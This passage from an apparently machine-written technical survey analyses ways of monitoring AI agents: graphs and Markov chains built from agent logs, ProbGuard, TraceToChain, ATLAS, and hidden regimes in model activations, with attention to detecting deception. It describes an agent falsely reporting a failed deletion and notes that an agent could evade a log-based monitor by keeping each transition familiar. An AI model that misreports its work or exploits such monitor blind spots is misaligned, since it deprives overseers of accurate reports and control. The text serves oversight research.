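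A dangerous transition may be much rarer than one run in a hundred. At one in 10,000, the same formula gives a required sample of about 69,000 runs. The 1,600 training runs used for the SWE-agent graph would have about a 15 per cent chance of containing such a transition. If it appeared once, step 4 would normally delete it, so a safety analysis should leave that step out.

A missing arrow can mean that the harness forbids the jump or only that nobody has seen it yet. An analyst cannot tell which from the logs, but often can from the harness's code. Marking each missing arrow as forbidden or unseen is worthwhile before drawing conclusions about what the agent cannot do.

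### One graph for four models

The tau2-bench logs contain runs by GPT-4.1, GPT-4.1-mini, o4-mini and Claude 3.7 Sonnet on the same tasks. A graph built from all four models' runs had a replay fitness of 1.000 on each model's runs. Cho and colleagues conclude that the harness, tools and tasks shape the graph more than the language model does.

The perfect score is weak evidence that the four models behave alike. The pooled graph includes every transition that occurred at least twice in any of the models' runs, so it would score almost as well if they behaved quite differently. Building the graph from one model's runs and replaying another's is more informative, and gives an average fitness of 0.962 on the airline tasks, 0.972 on retail and 0.990 on telecom. Most transitions, but not all, are common to all four models. The states could hardly have differed, since most are tool names and every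 model had the same tools.

Models also differ in how often they make each transition. A failure predictor trained on one model's runs had an average AUROC of 0.877 on that model and 0.786 on the other three. On a much larger scale, *On the Behavioral Traits of LLM Agents* (Zhao, Gao and colleagues, 2026) computed 318 features from 27,803 runs by 80 models in 50 harnesses, including the probability that one kind of behaviour follows another. After removing the average effects of task and harness, the study found that 79 features still distinguished the models consistently. The threshold was fairly low, since the model had to account for only a tenth of the remaining variation. About a third of the candidate features also measured word choice rather than actions.

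These findings are consistent if the harness largely determines which jumps are possible and the model influences how often each one happens. An overseer who installs a new model in an old harness can probably keep most of the graph, but should re-estimate the probabilities and watch for new jumps.

### What the visible graph can reveal

A graph that mostly reflects the harness can still expose some misbehaviour. Suppose a customer-service agent must get confirmation before it issues a refund. Searching the graph will list every route to the refund that skips the confirmation state. Some of those routes will combine parts of different runs that never occur in the same run, so each route needs checking. The graph also makes loops easy to count. Failed SWE-agent runs returned to earlier states about twice as often as successful ones, but on WebArena, a web-browsing benchmark, successful runs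 looped more.

The graph cannot reveal the false report in the earlier deletion example, because the log becomes *delete file, tool text, assistant text* whether the deletion succeeded or failed. These symbols don't record the status code or whether the final message is true. They also omit the tool's arguments, so deleting the wrong file produces the same path as deleting the right one. An agent could also evade detection deliberately, since any run will replay if each pair of adjacent symbols is already in the graph.

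On tau2-bench, Cho and colleagues built separate graphs from successful and failed runs and found that they had the same structure and differed only in their frequencies. On SWE-agent, the successful runs used 9 of the 25 states, while the failed runs used all 25. Part of this difference may reflect the larger number of failed runs, since the dataset has about five failures for every success and the 16 extra states were rare variants of tool output.

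Adding the deletion's status as a predicate would give successful and failed deletions different paths, but the final message would still have the same symbol whether it was true or false.

### Adding safety facts: ProbGuard

ProbGuard puts safety into the state from the start, because its states are combinations of predicates and experts mark the unsafe ones. It smooths its transition counts to allow for possible jumps that the logs happen to lack. If $n_{ij}$ is the number of recorded jumps from state $i$ to state $j$, $n_i$ is the number of all jumps from $i$, and $k_i$ is the number of jumps from $i$ that the experts consider possible, the estimated probability is

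$$\hat{P}(j \mid i) = \frac{n_{ij} + 1}{n_i + k_i}.$$

In the kitchen example, if three jumps are possible from the state with the stove off, smoothing changes the estimated probability of turning the stove on from 31/184 (16.8 per cent) to 32/187 (17.1 per cent). A possible jump that never occurred gets 1/187, or about 0.5 per cent, whereas the graph of adjacent pairs would leave it out. Impossible jumps keep a probability of zero.

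Model-checking software then computes, for each state, the probability that the run will never enter an unsafe one. The monitor looks up this number at every step and intervenes if it falls below a threshold. It can stop the agent or add a warning to its prompt. Wang and colleagues tested both responses on a simulated household agent running GPT-4o-mini, with these results:

| Monitor | Unsafe runs | Tasks completed |
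|---|---|---|
| None | 40.6% | 59.4% |
| Stop if the chance of staying safe is below 0.5 | 21.4% | 41.1% |
| Stop if it is below 0.9 | 2.6% | 10.4% |
| Warn if it is below 0.9 | 14.1% | 47.7% |

The strictest setting prevents harm mostly by stopping the agent from finishing its work, since 87 per cent of its runs end with neither a completed task nor an unsafe outcome. The warning strikes a much better balance between safety and completed work, but it depends on the agent responding to it, and an agent that had been misreporting on purpose might not.

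Wang and colleagues also tested ProbGuard on Apollo, a self-driving system that does not use a language model. With a threshold of 0.3, the monitor raised no false alarms on safe drives. Its warnings in seven scenarios came between 0.01 and 15.84 seconds before the violation. The earliest warning in the paper came 38.66 seconds before the violation, but it required a threshold of 0.7, at which the false-alarm rate was 100 per cent.

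The chains in both tests came from 30 runs per task or scenario. By the paper's analysis, estimating every such probability for the household agent to within 0.1, with 95 per cent confidence, would take between 530 and about 100,000 runs. This guarantee would cover only sampling error. If the predicates omit something that affects the agent's behaviour, more runs will not correct the estimate.

Much of the method's value comes from the predicates. When Cho and colleagues ran the same reachability calculation on plain activities, its best AUROC for predicting failure averaged 0.641 across five datasets.

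### An absorbing chain, worked through

If an unsafe state is reachable from everywhere in a finite Markov chain, a run that never ends will eventually enter it with probability 1. Every state would then look equally hopeless. To get a useful forecast, the modeller adds absorbing states, which the chain never leaves, for the ways in which a run can end. Suppose an agent has two ordinary modes and two endings, with these probabilities at each step:

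| From | To planning | To tool use | To success | To failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planning | 0.20 | 0.70 | 0.08 | 0.02 |
| Tool use | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.15 | 0.05 |

Let $f_P$ be the probability of ending in failure from planning and $f_T$ the same probability from tool use. From planning, the run can fail at once, or it can move to a mode and fail later from there. The same holds for tool use, so

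$$f_P = 0.02 + 0.2f_P + 0.7f_T,$$
$$f_T = 0.05 + 0.5f_P + 0.3f_T.$$

The equation for tool use gives $0.7f_T = 0.05 + 0.5f_P$. Substituting this into the equation for planning gives $0.3f_P = 0.07$, so $f_P = 0.233$ and $f_T = 0.238$. An agent that fails on 2 per cent of planning steps and 5 per cent of tool steps will therefore fail in almost a quarter of its runs.

For larger chains the standard tool is the fundamental matrix. If $Q$ contains the probabilities of moving between ordinary modes and $I$ is the identity matrix, then

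$$N = (I - Q)^{-1} = \begin{pmatrix} 3.33 & 3.33 \\ 2.38 & 3.81 \end{pmatrix}.$$

Each entry is the expected number of visits to the column's mode, starting from the row's mode. A run that starts in planning spends on average 3.33 steps in each mode, or 6.67 in total. Multiplying the visits by the failure probabilities again gives $3.33 \times 0.02 + 3.33 \times 0.05 = 0.233$. The two terms also show how much each mode contributes to failure, and so where an improvement would help. If better tools turned two of every five tool-use failures into successes, the total failure rate would fall to 16.7 per cent.

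However, this chain would make a poor monitor. The risk of failing at the next step is 2 per cent in planning and 5 per cent in tool use, but the risk of eventually failing is almost the same in both, at 23.3 and 23.8 per cent. With ProbGuard's threshold at 0.9, the monitor would intervene at the first step of every run, and at 0.7 it would never intervene. To give a useful warning, the chain needs states whose eventual risks differ more, such as a state for a failed tool call that the agent has not yet acknowledged.

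The result is also sensitive to small samples. If the 5 per cent came from 5 failures in 100 tool steps, its 95 per cent confidence interval would run from about 1.6 to 11.3 per cent. If the success probability changes to offset this and everything else stays fixed, the overall failure rate could be from 12 to 44 per cent.

### Testing whether the chain fits: TraceToChain

*Measuring the Unmeasurable* (Tran-Truong and Le, 2026) automates this kind of analysis with a procedure called TraceToChain and adds tests of whether the logs support the chain. The procedure turns each step of a run into a list of features, such as the type of tool, whether the step is a retry and any error code. It groups similar steps into clusters, which become the ordinary modes, and adds success and failure as absorbing states. It then estimates the transition probabilities from smoothed counts, with uncertainty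 intervals.

An order test then checks whether the current state is enough to predict the next one, by comparing the chain with a second-order chain, in which the next state depends on the last two. A second-order chain always fits at least as well, so the comparison uses the Akaike information criterion, which penalises each extra parameter. A goodness-of-fit test compares how long successful runs take in the logs with how long the chain predicts they will take. TraceToChain accepts the chain only if it passes both tests.

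The goodness-of-fit test and the order test are both necessary. Tran-Truong and Le generated 15 sets of runs from second-order chains and fitted first-order chains to them. The goodness-of-fit test accepted all 15 fitted chains, because a chain can match the timing of success and still misrepresent the route. The order test rejected all 15. When the data came from a first-order chain, the combined procedure accepted the first-order model in all 30 trials.

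The SWE-agent figures above suggest that a chain over plain activities would often fail the order test, since a second step of memory removed about a quarter of the remaining uncertainty. A chain that passes may still miss longer dependencies, because the test adds only one earlier step, and an agent's report may depend on a status code it read many steps before.

The main validation used seven controlled frameworks modelled on well-known agent designs. For each one, Tran-Truong and Le generated 400 synthetic runs, fitted the chain to half of them and compared its predictions with the other half. The predicted and observed chances of success by a given step never differed by more than 0.053. But the synthetic runs came from an absorbing chain with some noise added, so the result shows that TraceToChain can recover a chain when one exists, not that real agents behave like one. They left raw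 runs from benchmarks such as SWE-bench and tau-bench to future work.

Pooling easy and hard tasks also hides differences in their success rates, a problem the same paper analyses. The worked chain succeeds in 76.7 per cent of runs from planning, so five independent runs would all succeed 26 per cent of the time. Suppose instead that half the tasks have a success rate of 95 per cent and the other half 58.3 per cent. The average is the same, but five runs on one task would all succeed 42 per cent of the time. Tran-Truong and Le prove that hidden variation always raises the chance that repeated runs all succeed, and they propose using the gap between the observed rate and the pooled chain's prediction as a warning sign. An overseer should take this gap seriously, because the pooled chain would put the risk of failure on hard tasks at 23.3 per cent when it is actually 41.7 per cent.

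### States inferred from what follows: ATLAS

*ATLAS* (Lopez-Miguel, Bartocci and colleagues, 2026) uses the transitions to help decide the states, whereas ProbGuard and TraceToChain both fix the states before learning the transitions. A language model first reads the runs and proposes categories for the agent's actions and their results. It merges categories with similar meanings, then labels every step with an action and a result. The Alergia algorithm learns a Markov chain from the labelled sequences.

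Alergia keeps two nodes with the same label separate if different steps tend to follow them. A state can therefore encode some relevant history without anyone defining a predicate for it. Lopez-Miguel and colleagues call such states latent behavioural states. They come entirely from the visible trace, unlike the latent regimes that other researchers find in activations. In the deletion example, ATLAS could label a failed deletion as an error and keep the steps that follow it separate from those of other runs, if the language model chose suitable categories and the logs contained enough failures.

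The case study ran an agent 20 times on each of 12 deliberately vulnerable Linux machines, where it tried to gain administrator rights. On one machine, a single command revealed that the agent could already run anything as administrator. In the learned chain, the agent exploited this immediately in only 30 per cent of cases and otherwise kept exploring. The researchers also used the chains to guide weaker language models one step at a time. With this help, a 14-billion-parameter model succeeded in 23 of 60 attempts, up from 1 of 60 without it.

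That improvement suggests the chains contain useful information about how to do the task, but it is weak evidence that their probabilities are accurate. One chain had 57 states, and 20 runs of at most 20 turns contain at most 400 steps, or about seven per state. The same language model produced the runs and labelled them, so it may have repeated its own misreadings when labelling. Lopez-Miguel and colleagues suggest using such chains to detect unusual behaviour while an agent is running, but have not yet tested this.

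## Finding hidden regimes in a model's activations

Two runs can produce the same log even though the language model computes different things, and a graph built from logs cannot distinguish them. Several research groups have therefore looked for hidden regimes in models' activations during reasoning. Nobody labels these regimes in advance, so the fitting procedure could find one that no log entry marks, such as a model having settled on a false claim. It could also return regimes that do not exist, since a procedure set to find four regimes will find four in almost any data.

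### The switching linear dynamical system

Let $x_t$ be a short vector computed from the activations at step $t$, and let $q_t$ be the regime at that step, one of $K$. A switching linear dynamical system consists of two equations:

$$\Pr(q_{t+1} = j \mid q_t = i) = p_{ij},$$
$$x_{t+1} = A_{q_t} x_t + b_{q_t} + \varepsilon_t, \qquad \varepsilon_t \sim \mathcal{N}(0, \Sigma_{q_t}).$$

The first makes the regimes a Markov chain, like the chains fitted to logs, except that nobody observes the regime directly. The second is the flow within a regime, with a matrix $A$, an offset $b$ and Gaussian noise $\varepsilon_t$ with covariance $\Sigma$. All three differ between regimes.

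A thermostat sampled once per time unit nearly fits this form. The next temperature is $0.905x_t$ with the heater off and $0.905x_t + 4.76$ with it on. An observer who saw only the temperatures could infer when the heater was on, because 20 degrees leads to 18.1 with it off and 22.9 with it on. However, the thermostat switches when the temperature reaches a guard, whereas this basic model has no guards and switches with fixed probabilities regardless of $x_t$. A later section covers an extension that adds guards.

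### Fitting by expectation-maximisation

A researcher who knew the regimes could fit the rules with one ordinary regression per regime. One who knew the rules could infer the regimes by checking which rule best explained each movement. Expectation-maximisation, or EM, starts from a rough guess and alternates between the two problems:

1. In the expectation step, hold the rules fixed and compute $\gamma_t(j)$, the probability that regime $j$ produced the movement at step $t$. A forward pass through the run gathers the evidence from earlier steps, and a backward pass adds the evidence from later ones.
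2. In the maximisation step, hold these probabilities fixed and refit each regime's rule by choosing the $A_j$ and $b_j$ that minimise

$$\sum_t \gamma_t(j)\, \lVert x_{t+1} - A_j x_t - b_j \rVert^2.$$

The remaining errors give the new $\Sigma_j$. The new $p_{ij}$ is the expected number of jumps from $i$ to $j$ divided by the expected number of steps spent in $i$.

Suppose regime 1 usually moves a one-dimensional state up by 1 and regime 2 usually moves it down by 1, both with noise of standard deviation 1. At one step, regime 1 has a probability of 80 per cent based on the rest of the run, and the state then moves by −0.5. That movement is 2.7 times as likely under regime 2 as under regime 1, so the probability of regime 1 falls to about 60 per cent. In the next regression, this step has a weight of 0.6 for regime 1 and 0.4 for regime 2.

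Each round of EM fits the data at least as well as the last. EM can still settle on a poor solution, so researchers normally run it from several starting points.

The backward pass can inflate $R^2$, the score researchers usually report. $R^2$ is the share of the variation in the next vector that the prediction accounts for, so a perfect prediction scores 1 and always predicting the average scores 0. If researchers infer the regime partly from where the state went next, the prediction uses information about the vector it is meant to predict. Suppose the movements are pure Gaussian noise, and someone assigns the upward ones to one regime and the downward ones to another after seeing them. Predicting each regime's average movement then gives an $R^2$ of $2/\pi$, or about 0.64, although the movements can't be predicted in advance. In a fair test, the regime has to be inferred from the past alone,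 as it would be in live monitoring.

### Four regimes in written reasoning

Carson and Reisizadeh fitted a switching linear dynamical system to the sentence-end vectors of eight open models, including Llama-2-70B and Mistral-7B, as they answered maths and common-sense questions. The data contain about 40,000 sentence-to-sentence transitions from 9,800 runs, or about four per run, so few runs can show a long-lasting regime.

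The 40 dimensions they kept account for about half the variance. An appendix gives the relative size of the discarded part as 0.50, but by the formula beside it, that would mean the projection keeps three quarters of the variance. With either figure, their upper bound on leakage (the influence of the discarded directions on the predicted movement) is at least 0.50, so it doesn't support their assumption that leakage is small.

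Carson and Reisizadeh first fitted a single linear rule to all the data, which had an $R^2$ of about 0.51. The distribution of its errors had several peaks. They fitted a mixture of Gaussians to these errors, and four components scored best on two standard criteria that penalise extra parameters. The switching model with four regimes reached an $R^2$ of about 0.68 on held-out runs. They suggest that the regimes correspond to activities such as breaking a problem down, exploring, putting together an answer and looping in failure, but they don't test these names against labelled text.

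Removing parts of the model showed how much each contributes:

| Version | Held-out $R^2$ |
|---|---|
| Four regimes, 40 dimensions | 0.74 |
| Four regimes, all dimensions | 0.60 |
| One regime, 40 dimensions | 0.58 |
| Single linear rule, for reference | 0.51 |
| Four regimes, each with a constant average movement | 0.35 |

The last row shows that the regime alone predicts little. The current position matters more, which is a reason to keep continuous variables in the automaton as well as a list of modes.

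The first row differs from the 0.68 in the paper's text, although both describe the full model on held-out data, and the paper doesn't explain why. It also refers to seven benchmarks but lists eight. Carson and Reisizadeh define the regime probabilities used for prediction as depending only on past vectors, but say they computed them with the forward and backward passes. If the backward pass contributed, the reported $R^2$ is too high.

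The several peaks in the errors are also weaker evidence of regimes than they seem. The corpus pools eight models, and differences between models could produce separate clusters even if no model ever switched. The researchers also discarded the smallest movements, which leaves a gap in the middle of the distribution. It would help to check whether each regime appears in every model and whether single runs move between regimes.

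The learned dynamics transfer poorly between model families. A system fitted to Llama-2-70B on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, had an $R^2$ of 0.73 on the same model and task, and 0.65 on the same model with a different question set, StrategyQA. On Mistral-7B it fell to 0.48 for GSM8K and 0.37 for StrategyQA, and on Phi-3-medium answering questions about everyday physics it was 0.28. Part of this drop may come from how the coordinates of unrelated networks were matched, which the paper doesn't describe. An overseer who replaces the language model can keep most of a graph built from harness logs, but will probably have to refit the regimes from scratch.

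### Talking a model into a false belief

The same paper contains the experiment closest to the concerns of an overseer. Llama-2-70B and Gemma-7B-IT wrote about twelve misinformation themes, such as health myths and conspiracy theories. In some runs the prompts stayed neutral, and in others the researchers inserted misleading prompts at set points. This gave about 3,000 runs of roughly 50 sentences each. At every sentence a separate query asked the model whether the false claim was true, and the researchers computed a belief score,

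$$\frac{P(\text{True})}{P(\text{True}) + P(\text{False})}.$$

Most scores were close to 0 or 1. Carson and Reisizadeh fitted three regimes, which they describe as factual, transitional and misinformed. Misleading prompts greatly increased the probability of jumping to the misinformed regime, whose dynamics then pulled the state towards high belief scores. The switching model predicted whether the final score would exceed 0.5 with an accuracy of 0.88 for Llama and 0.85 for Gemma. It predicted the next vector with an $R^2$ of 0.72 for Llama and 0.69 for Gemma.

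The baselines' scores in the text differ from those in the results table. One baseline is a gated recurrent unit (GRU), a small neural network that keeps a running memory and has no discrete regimes.

| Baseline result | In the text | In the table |
|---|---|---|
| Linear model, $R^2$ | about 0.45 | 0.33 to 0.35 |
| GRU, $R^2$ | 0.57 to 0.58 | 0.46 to 0.48 |
| All baselines, accuracy on final belief | 0.62 to 0.78 | 0.52 to 0.68 |

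The switching model is ahead in both sets of figures, but its accuracy lead over the best baseline for Llama is 10 points in one set and 20 in the other. The paper also does not report how many runs ended in belief or how many sentences the model had processed when it made the forecast, so it is hard to tell how much warning an overseer would get.

The score is the log-odds between "True" and "False" squashed into the range 0 to 1, so scores can pile up near 0 and 1 even if the model does not have two internal conditions. If the log-odds were spread evenly from −10 to 10, with no clusters, 86 per cent of the scores would be below 0.2 or above 0.8. Looking for a gap in the log-odds would be a better test.

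In simulated runs, the researchers represented each misleading prompt as a small, fixed shift in the state. In a hybrid automaton, this shift would be a reset, and a model of an agent could represent a tool result the same way.

### Regimes before and after reasoning training

Harrasse and colleagues compared base models with versions trained for reasoning, in four pairs ranging from 1.5 to 32 billion parameters. They replaced the projection with one trained using CEBRA, a method from neuroscience. A small network learns to give similar short vectors to neighbouring sentences of one solution, and dissimilar vectors to distant sentences or sentences from other problems. They then fitted a switching linear system to these vectors by EM. They chose the number of regimes by minimising the Bayesian information criterion (BIC), which combines a measure of fit with a penalty for each parameter.

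These are the averages over four sets of maths and general-knowledge questions, with the base model first in each cell:

| Model pair | Effective number of regimes | Chance of staying in a regime | Distance from random switching |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-8B | 4.60 → 4.65 | 0.70 → 0.82 | 0.48 → 0.60 |
| Qwen-1.5B | 2.60 → 5.30 | 0.78 → 0.79 | 0.39 → 0.61 |
| Qwen-14B | 3.00 → 5.80 | 0.78 → 0.77 | 0.43 → 0.58 |
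| Qwen-32B and QwQ-32B | 5.25 → 5.59 | 0.74 → 0.79 | 0.55 → 0.60 |

The effective number gives less weight to regimes that a model seldom uses. The last column measures how far the transition probabilities are from uniform. This distance rises in every pair, and Harrasse and colleagues treat the rise as their most consistent evidence that reasoning training reorganises the dynamics.

However, it adds almost no information to the other two columns. If a chain with $K$ regimes stays in its current regime with probability $p$ and spreads the remaining probability thinly over the others, its distance from uniform switching is $p - 1/K$. With the effective number of regimes as $K$, this formula reproduces all eight figures to within 0.02. In the two smaller Qwen pairs, the distance rises almost entirely because BIC chose more regimes.

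A comparison that fixes the number of regimes at five is more convincing. In all 12 combinations of model and question set, the reasoning version was more likely to stay in its current regime. The difference remained on the GSM8K problems that both versions had solved. Qwen-14B's average stay in a regime rose from 2.86 sentences to 8.65.

The group ran several controls to find out where the regimes come from. An embedding trained to make neighbouring sentences look alike could create persistence by itself, so they retrained it on pairs of non-adjacent sentences from the same run. For Qwen-14B on GSM8K, the base model's chance of staying in the same regime dropped from 0.74 to 0.50, and the reasoning version's from 0.82 to 0.76. Some of the persistence was an artefact, especially in the base model, but the gap between the versions remained in all 12 settings. Removing a term meant to encourage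 persistence from the fitting procedure changed very little.

They also shuffled the sentences within each run before fitting. For the reasoning version of Qwen-14B on GSM8K, the average stay in a regime fell from 7.98 sentences to 3.04, and the gain in $R^2$ over a single linear rule fell from +0.061 to −0.349. This is some evidence that the original gain did not come from hindsight, because a gain produced by fitting regimes to known outcomes should have survived the shuffling. In a state-swap test, the researchers kept the fitted rules but assigned them to the regimes at random, and predictions became much worse.

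The gains from switching are modest, though. On GSM8K and MATH-500, a harder set of maths problems, adding regimes raised the $R^2$ of a single linear rule by between 0.035 and 0.116. In all six model pairings reported for these two sets, the base model gained more than the reasoning version. In the middle layers, the switching model's $R^2$ was between 0.24 and 0.48 for reasoning models, so it left most of the movement in the embedding unexplained.

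To interpret the regimes, the group had another language model label each sentence with a stage of reasoning. In the reasoning version of Qwen-1.5B, one regime contained 78 per cent of the text about managing uncertainty and 68 per cent of the self-checking. Giving the final answer also had its own regime in each model studied, but planning tended to spread over several. This is a problem for a hybrid automaton that includes planning as a mode, because the activations may not distinguish planning from other activities.

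### Using the regimes to change what a model does

The evidence for a regime would be stronger if changing it changed the model's behaviour. Harrasse and colleagues tried to transfer the dynamics of a reasoning model to its base model. Every 20 tokens, they found the regime closest to the base model's current state and looked up the most likely next regime in the reasoning model. They then nudged the activations in the direction predicted by the next regime's rule. They tested this on problems that the base model had failed in all eight attempts, giving it eight new attempts with the nudges. Qwen-1.5B solved 60 per cent of these problems from GSM8K at least once, and the figure for the other five settings was between 22 and 46 per cent.

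The comparison score is zero because the experiment used only problems the model had already failed eight times in a row. A model with a 10 per cent chance of solving a problem will fail eight times in a row 43 per cent of the time, and at least one of eight fresh, unassisted attempts would succeed 57 per cent of the time. The experiment needs a second round of unassisted attempts and a round with random nudges of the same size. It also hardly tests switching, because the most likely next regime is normally the current one, so most nudges would have reinforced a regime instead of changing it.

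The second application, PrefixGuard, stops unpromising attempts early. It generates four partial solutions, each using a quarter of the token budget, and scores them partly by how much time they spend in regimes associated with wrong answers. It then continues the best one, generates some fresh attempts and picks a final answer. PrefixGuard beat self-consistency, a standard method that takes the most common answer from several attempts, in 11 of 12 settings. The average gain was 4.5 percentage points and the largest was 12.5. The exception was Qwen-14B on MMLU-Pro, a general-knowledge test, where PrefixGuard scored 2.1 points lower. Each setting had only 18 to 50 problems. The score also combines regime information with a separate measure of reasoning quality, so the regimes may not account for all of the improvement.

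The researchers explicitly do not claim that their findings apply to tool use, long-horizon planning or agents. This limit matters for oversight because the models they studied worked through self-contained problems without interruption, whereas an agent regularly receives text it did not write. A tool result could change the activations more than any regime switch does, so the fitted regimes might mostly separate text the agent wrote from text it received.

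### Learned macrostates

Instead of starting with discrete regimes, Ustaomeroglu and Qu (2026), in *Understanding, Predicting, and Steering LLM Behavior via Representational Effective Theory*, learn a continuous summary of the activations. They compare it to temperature and pressure, which describe a gas without tracking its molecules. An encoder $f$ reads all the activation vectors so far at one middle layer, written $X_t$, and compresses them into a macrostate of 128 numbers. A predictor $g$ estimates the next macrostate from the current one alone. Training minimises

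$$\lVert g(f(X_t)) - \bar{f}(X_{t+1}) \rVert_1,$$

where $\bar{f}$ is a slowly updated copy of the encoder. Without some such device, the encoder could satisfy the objective by giving every text the same macrostate.

This design helps with the aliasing problem in the deletion example, because the encoder can read the status code directly even if the last token's vector barely reflects it. However, the objective doesn't ensure that the encoder will keep the code. The encoder keeps whatever makes the next macrostate predictable, and a status that the agent won't mention for another thousand tokens may not make it more predictable.

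Each macrostate predicted the next one better than raw activations, principal components or sparse autoencoder features (learned features meant to be individually interpretable) predicted their own next values. Ustaomeroglu and Qu take this as evidence that the macrostate dynamics are approximately closed, which is similar to having the Markov property. Some advantage was to be expected, because only the macrostates were trained directly to predict their next state.

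To get readable phases, they divided the macrostates from GPT-OSS-20B as it solved maths problems into 64 clusters, then merged these into 12 groups. One run moved from setting up the problem to manipulating symbols, often broke off to resolve an ambiguity, then checked values and wrote up the answer. When they clustered raw activations the same way, the group assignments changed at seemingly arbitrary tokens. A panel of language models rated how well descriptions based on each method matched descriptions based on the full text. The macrostates scored 5.74 out of 10, against 3.52 for sparse autoencoder features and 4.86 for a variant trained to change slowly over time.

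In one test, the researchers gave the small model Pythia-160M prompts that switched abruptly between scenes, such as a football goal, a rainstorm and a library, so they knew where the changes were. The macrostates stayed similar within a scene and changed sharply at the boundaries. This shows that the encoder can detect a change in the text, but it is little evidence that the encoder can detect switches that happen inside the model while the text continues smoothly.

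Steering towards a cluster also changed the model's behaviour. When asked to add the numbers from 1 to 11, the model normally added them one by one, but it used the formula $n(n+1)/2$ when steered towards a cluster for recalling formulas. For the numbers from 1 to 61, it used the formula regardless of steering. Steering towards a cluster for resolving ambiguity produced the expected behaviour in 30 of 33 prompts, compared with 20 when steering with sparse autoencoder features.

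These clusters would not automatically include one for dishonesty. Macrostates trained without labels predicted sycophancy, in which a model agrees with a user's mistaken view, better than chance but worse than macrostates trained with labels.

### Markov chains over clustered activations

An older and simpler approach replaces the continuous state with a cluster label. In *LUNA*, Song, Xie and colleagues (2023) reduced activations to a few principal components and divided the space into a regular grid or clusters. They then either counted transitions between the cells to get a Markov chain or fitted a hidden Markov model, in which an unseen state produces the observed cells. They scored each cell for a property such as truthfulness by averaging over the examples that fell in it. Their best AUROC for detecting adversarial inputs, which are altered to cause mistakes, was about 0.83.

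A grid simply bins the activations, and the number of cells grows quickly with the number of dimensions. Ten divisions in each of three dimensions already make 1,000 cells. Song and colleagues therefore assessed the abstraction with checks from earlier research, including how often new data fall in unseen cells and whether small changes in the activations change the cell.

In *ReGA*, Wei, Wu and Sun (2026) used far fewer states by focusing on safety. They took middle-layer activations from 256 safe and 64 harmful examples, each used both as a prompt and as a full conversation, and extracted the eight directions with the most variation. They then divided this space into 32 clusters, which serve as the states. A cluster's safety score is the share of safe examples in it. The transition probabilities come from safe texts only, so an unusual transition also counts as a warning. The monitor adds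 up the scores of the last three states and the two transitions between them.

Across six models of about 7 billion parameters each, the average AUROC was 0.975 for harmful prompts and 0.985 for conversations. For prompts, cluster scores alone gave 0.920 and transition scores alone 0.865, so the dynamics added information that the current position lacked. On harmful examples from other datasets, accuracy averaged 87 per cent, but it was only 53 per cent for the Koala model. The task is also easier than detecting a misreport, because harmful requests usually differ from harmless ones in topic, whereas a false report about a deleted file has the same topic as a true one.

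### Switching or binning

Suppose a variable $x$ drifts slowly between −1 and 1, and a second variable $y$ equals $x^2$ one step later. This system follows a single smooth curve and never switches. If $x$ is spread evenly over its range, one linear rule for predicting $y$ has an $R^2$ of 0, while two linear rules, one for negative and one for positive $x$, have an $R^2$ of 0.94. Fitting a switching model would therefore produce two regimes, and they would persist because $x$ changes slowly. Swapping the two rules or shuffling the steps would ruin the predictions, so the regimes would pass most of the tests in the studies above.

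The available checks differ in whether a smooth system like this one could pass them:

| Check | Could a smooth system pass? | Who reported it |
|---|---|---|
| Several regimes beat one linear rule | Yes | Carson and Reisizadeh; Harrasse and colleagues |
| BIC or a similar criterion favours several regimes | Yes | Carson and Reisizadeh; Harrasse and colleagues |
| Swapping the rules or shuffling the steps hurts prediction | Yes | Harrasse and colleagues |
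| The regimes form a first-order Markov chain | Less easily | Harrasse and colleagues |
| Regimes beat a flexible model without regimes | Not if that model is well trained | Carson and Reisizadeh, for belief shifts only |

Passing the Markov check is some evidence that the regimes are not just bins of a continuous variable. A variable that has just crossed a bin boundary is still close to it and likely to cross back, so the recent past helps to predict the next regime even when the current regime is known. But EM already assumes a first-order chain, which makes the check easier to pass.

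The comparison with the GRU is the most direct evidence for switching in these studies. It is weakened because the reported scores disagree and it is unclear whether the regime probabilities came from past vectors alone. It also comes from a single experiment, in which the researchers used misleading prompts to cause the shifts in belief.

A modeller can test the regimes with three further checks, none of which appears in either paper. The first is to fit a smooth nonlinear model, simulate runs from it and apply the same procedure to them. If BIC again chooses four regimes, then finding four in the real data is little evidence that those regimes exist.

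We can also compare the fitted rules at the boundary between two regimes. In the example, the rules are approximately $y = x - 1/6$ and $y = -x - 1/6$, which give the same value at $x = 0$, where the regimes meet. The thermostat's rules differ by 4.76 degrees at every temperature.

The most informative check is whether the same position occurs in more than one regime and leads to different next steps. For example, a thermostat at 20 degrees may be heating or cooling, so the temperature alone does not determine the mode. If $x$ alone determines the regime, the regime is only a name for a region of the space. Clusters made by K-means or a grid, as in the macrostate and Markov-chain studies, always have this limitation because they are defined by position. Regimes may also appear to overlap only because a projection discarded a continuous variable that would explain the different next steps.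 The modeller should therefore repeat the fit with more dimensions to see whether the regimes remain.

Harrasse and colleagues prove that a model with too many regimes can split a real one into clones with identical dynamics. The model fits just as well, but the system appears to switch regimes more often because it moves between the clones. For example, if a regime accounts for half of all steps and lasts with probability 0.9, splitting it into two evenly mixed clones lowers the overall chance of staying in the same regime by 0.225. This suggests another test, since persistence might drop suddenly once the number of regimes exceeds the true one, whereas finer and finer bins would lower it gradually. The researchers describe such a sudden drop, but the figure they cite for it plots BIC instead of persistence.

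Regimes that fail these checks can still be useful. Straight pieces can approximate a curve, and a reachability calculation can use them if it accounts for the approximation error. But the modeller then chooses the number of modes for convenience, and has no reason to expect any of them to correspond to deception.

Agents allow a test that maths problems do not, because the harness logs exactly when the system switches between generating text and running a tool. A researcher could withhold those times from the fitting procedure and see whether it recovers them. If it misses them, it should not be trusted to find switches that the log does not record. Success would be weaker evidence than failure, because tool calls have a distinctive format that makes them easier to detect than misreports.

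## Detecting deception-relevant states

To be a mode, deception would need its own dynamics, some duration and a jump that starts it, and it may have none of these. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (2025) sets out the standard philosophical definition, on which to deceive is to intentionally cause another agent to form a false belief. Whether a report deceives therefore depends on what the agent observed and what it was trying to do. In the deletion example, a false report is deception only if the agent read the status code correctly and hid the failure. The activations behind such a report need not occupy a separate region of activation space.

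Deception also takes forms that have little in common. *From Hallucination to Scheming* (2026) distinguishes fabrication, omission and pragmatic distortion (misleading someone with true statements). An agent that leaves the failed deletion out of its report writes no false sentence, so a detector of false statements would miss the omission.

### Whether deception lasts

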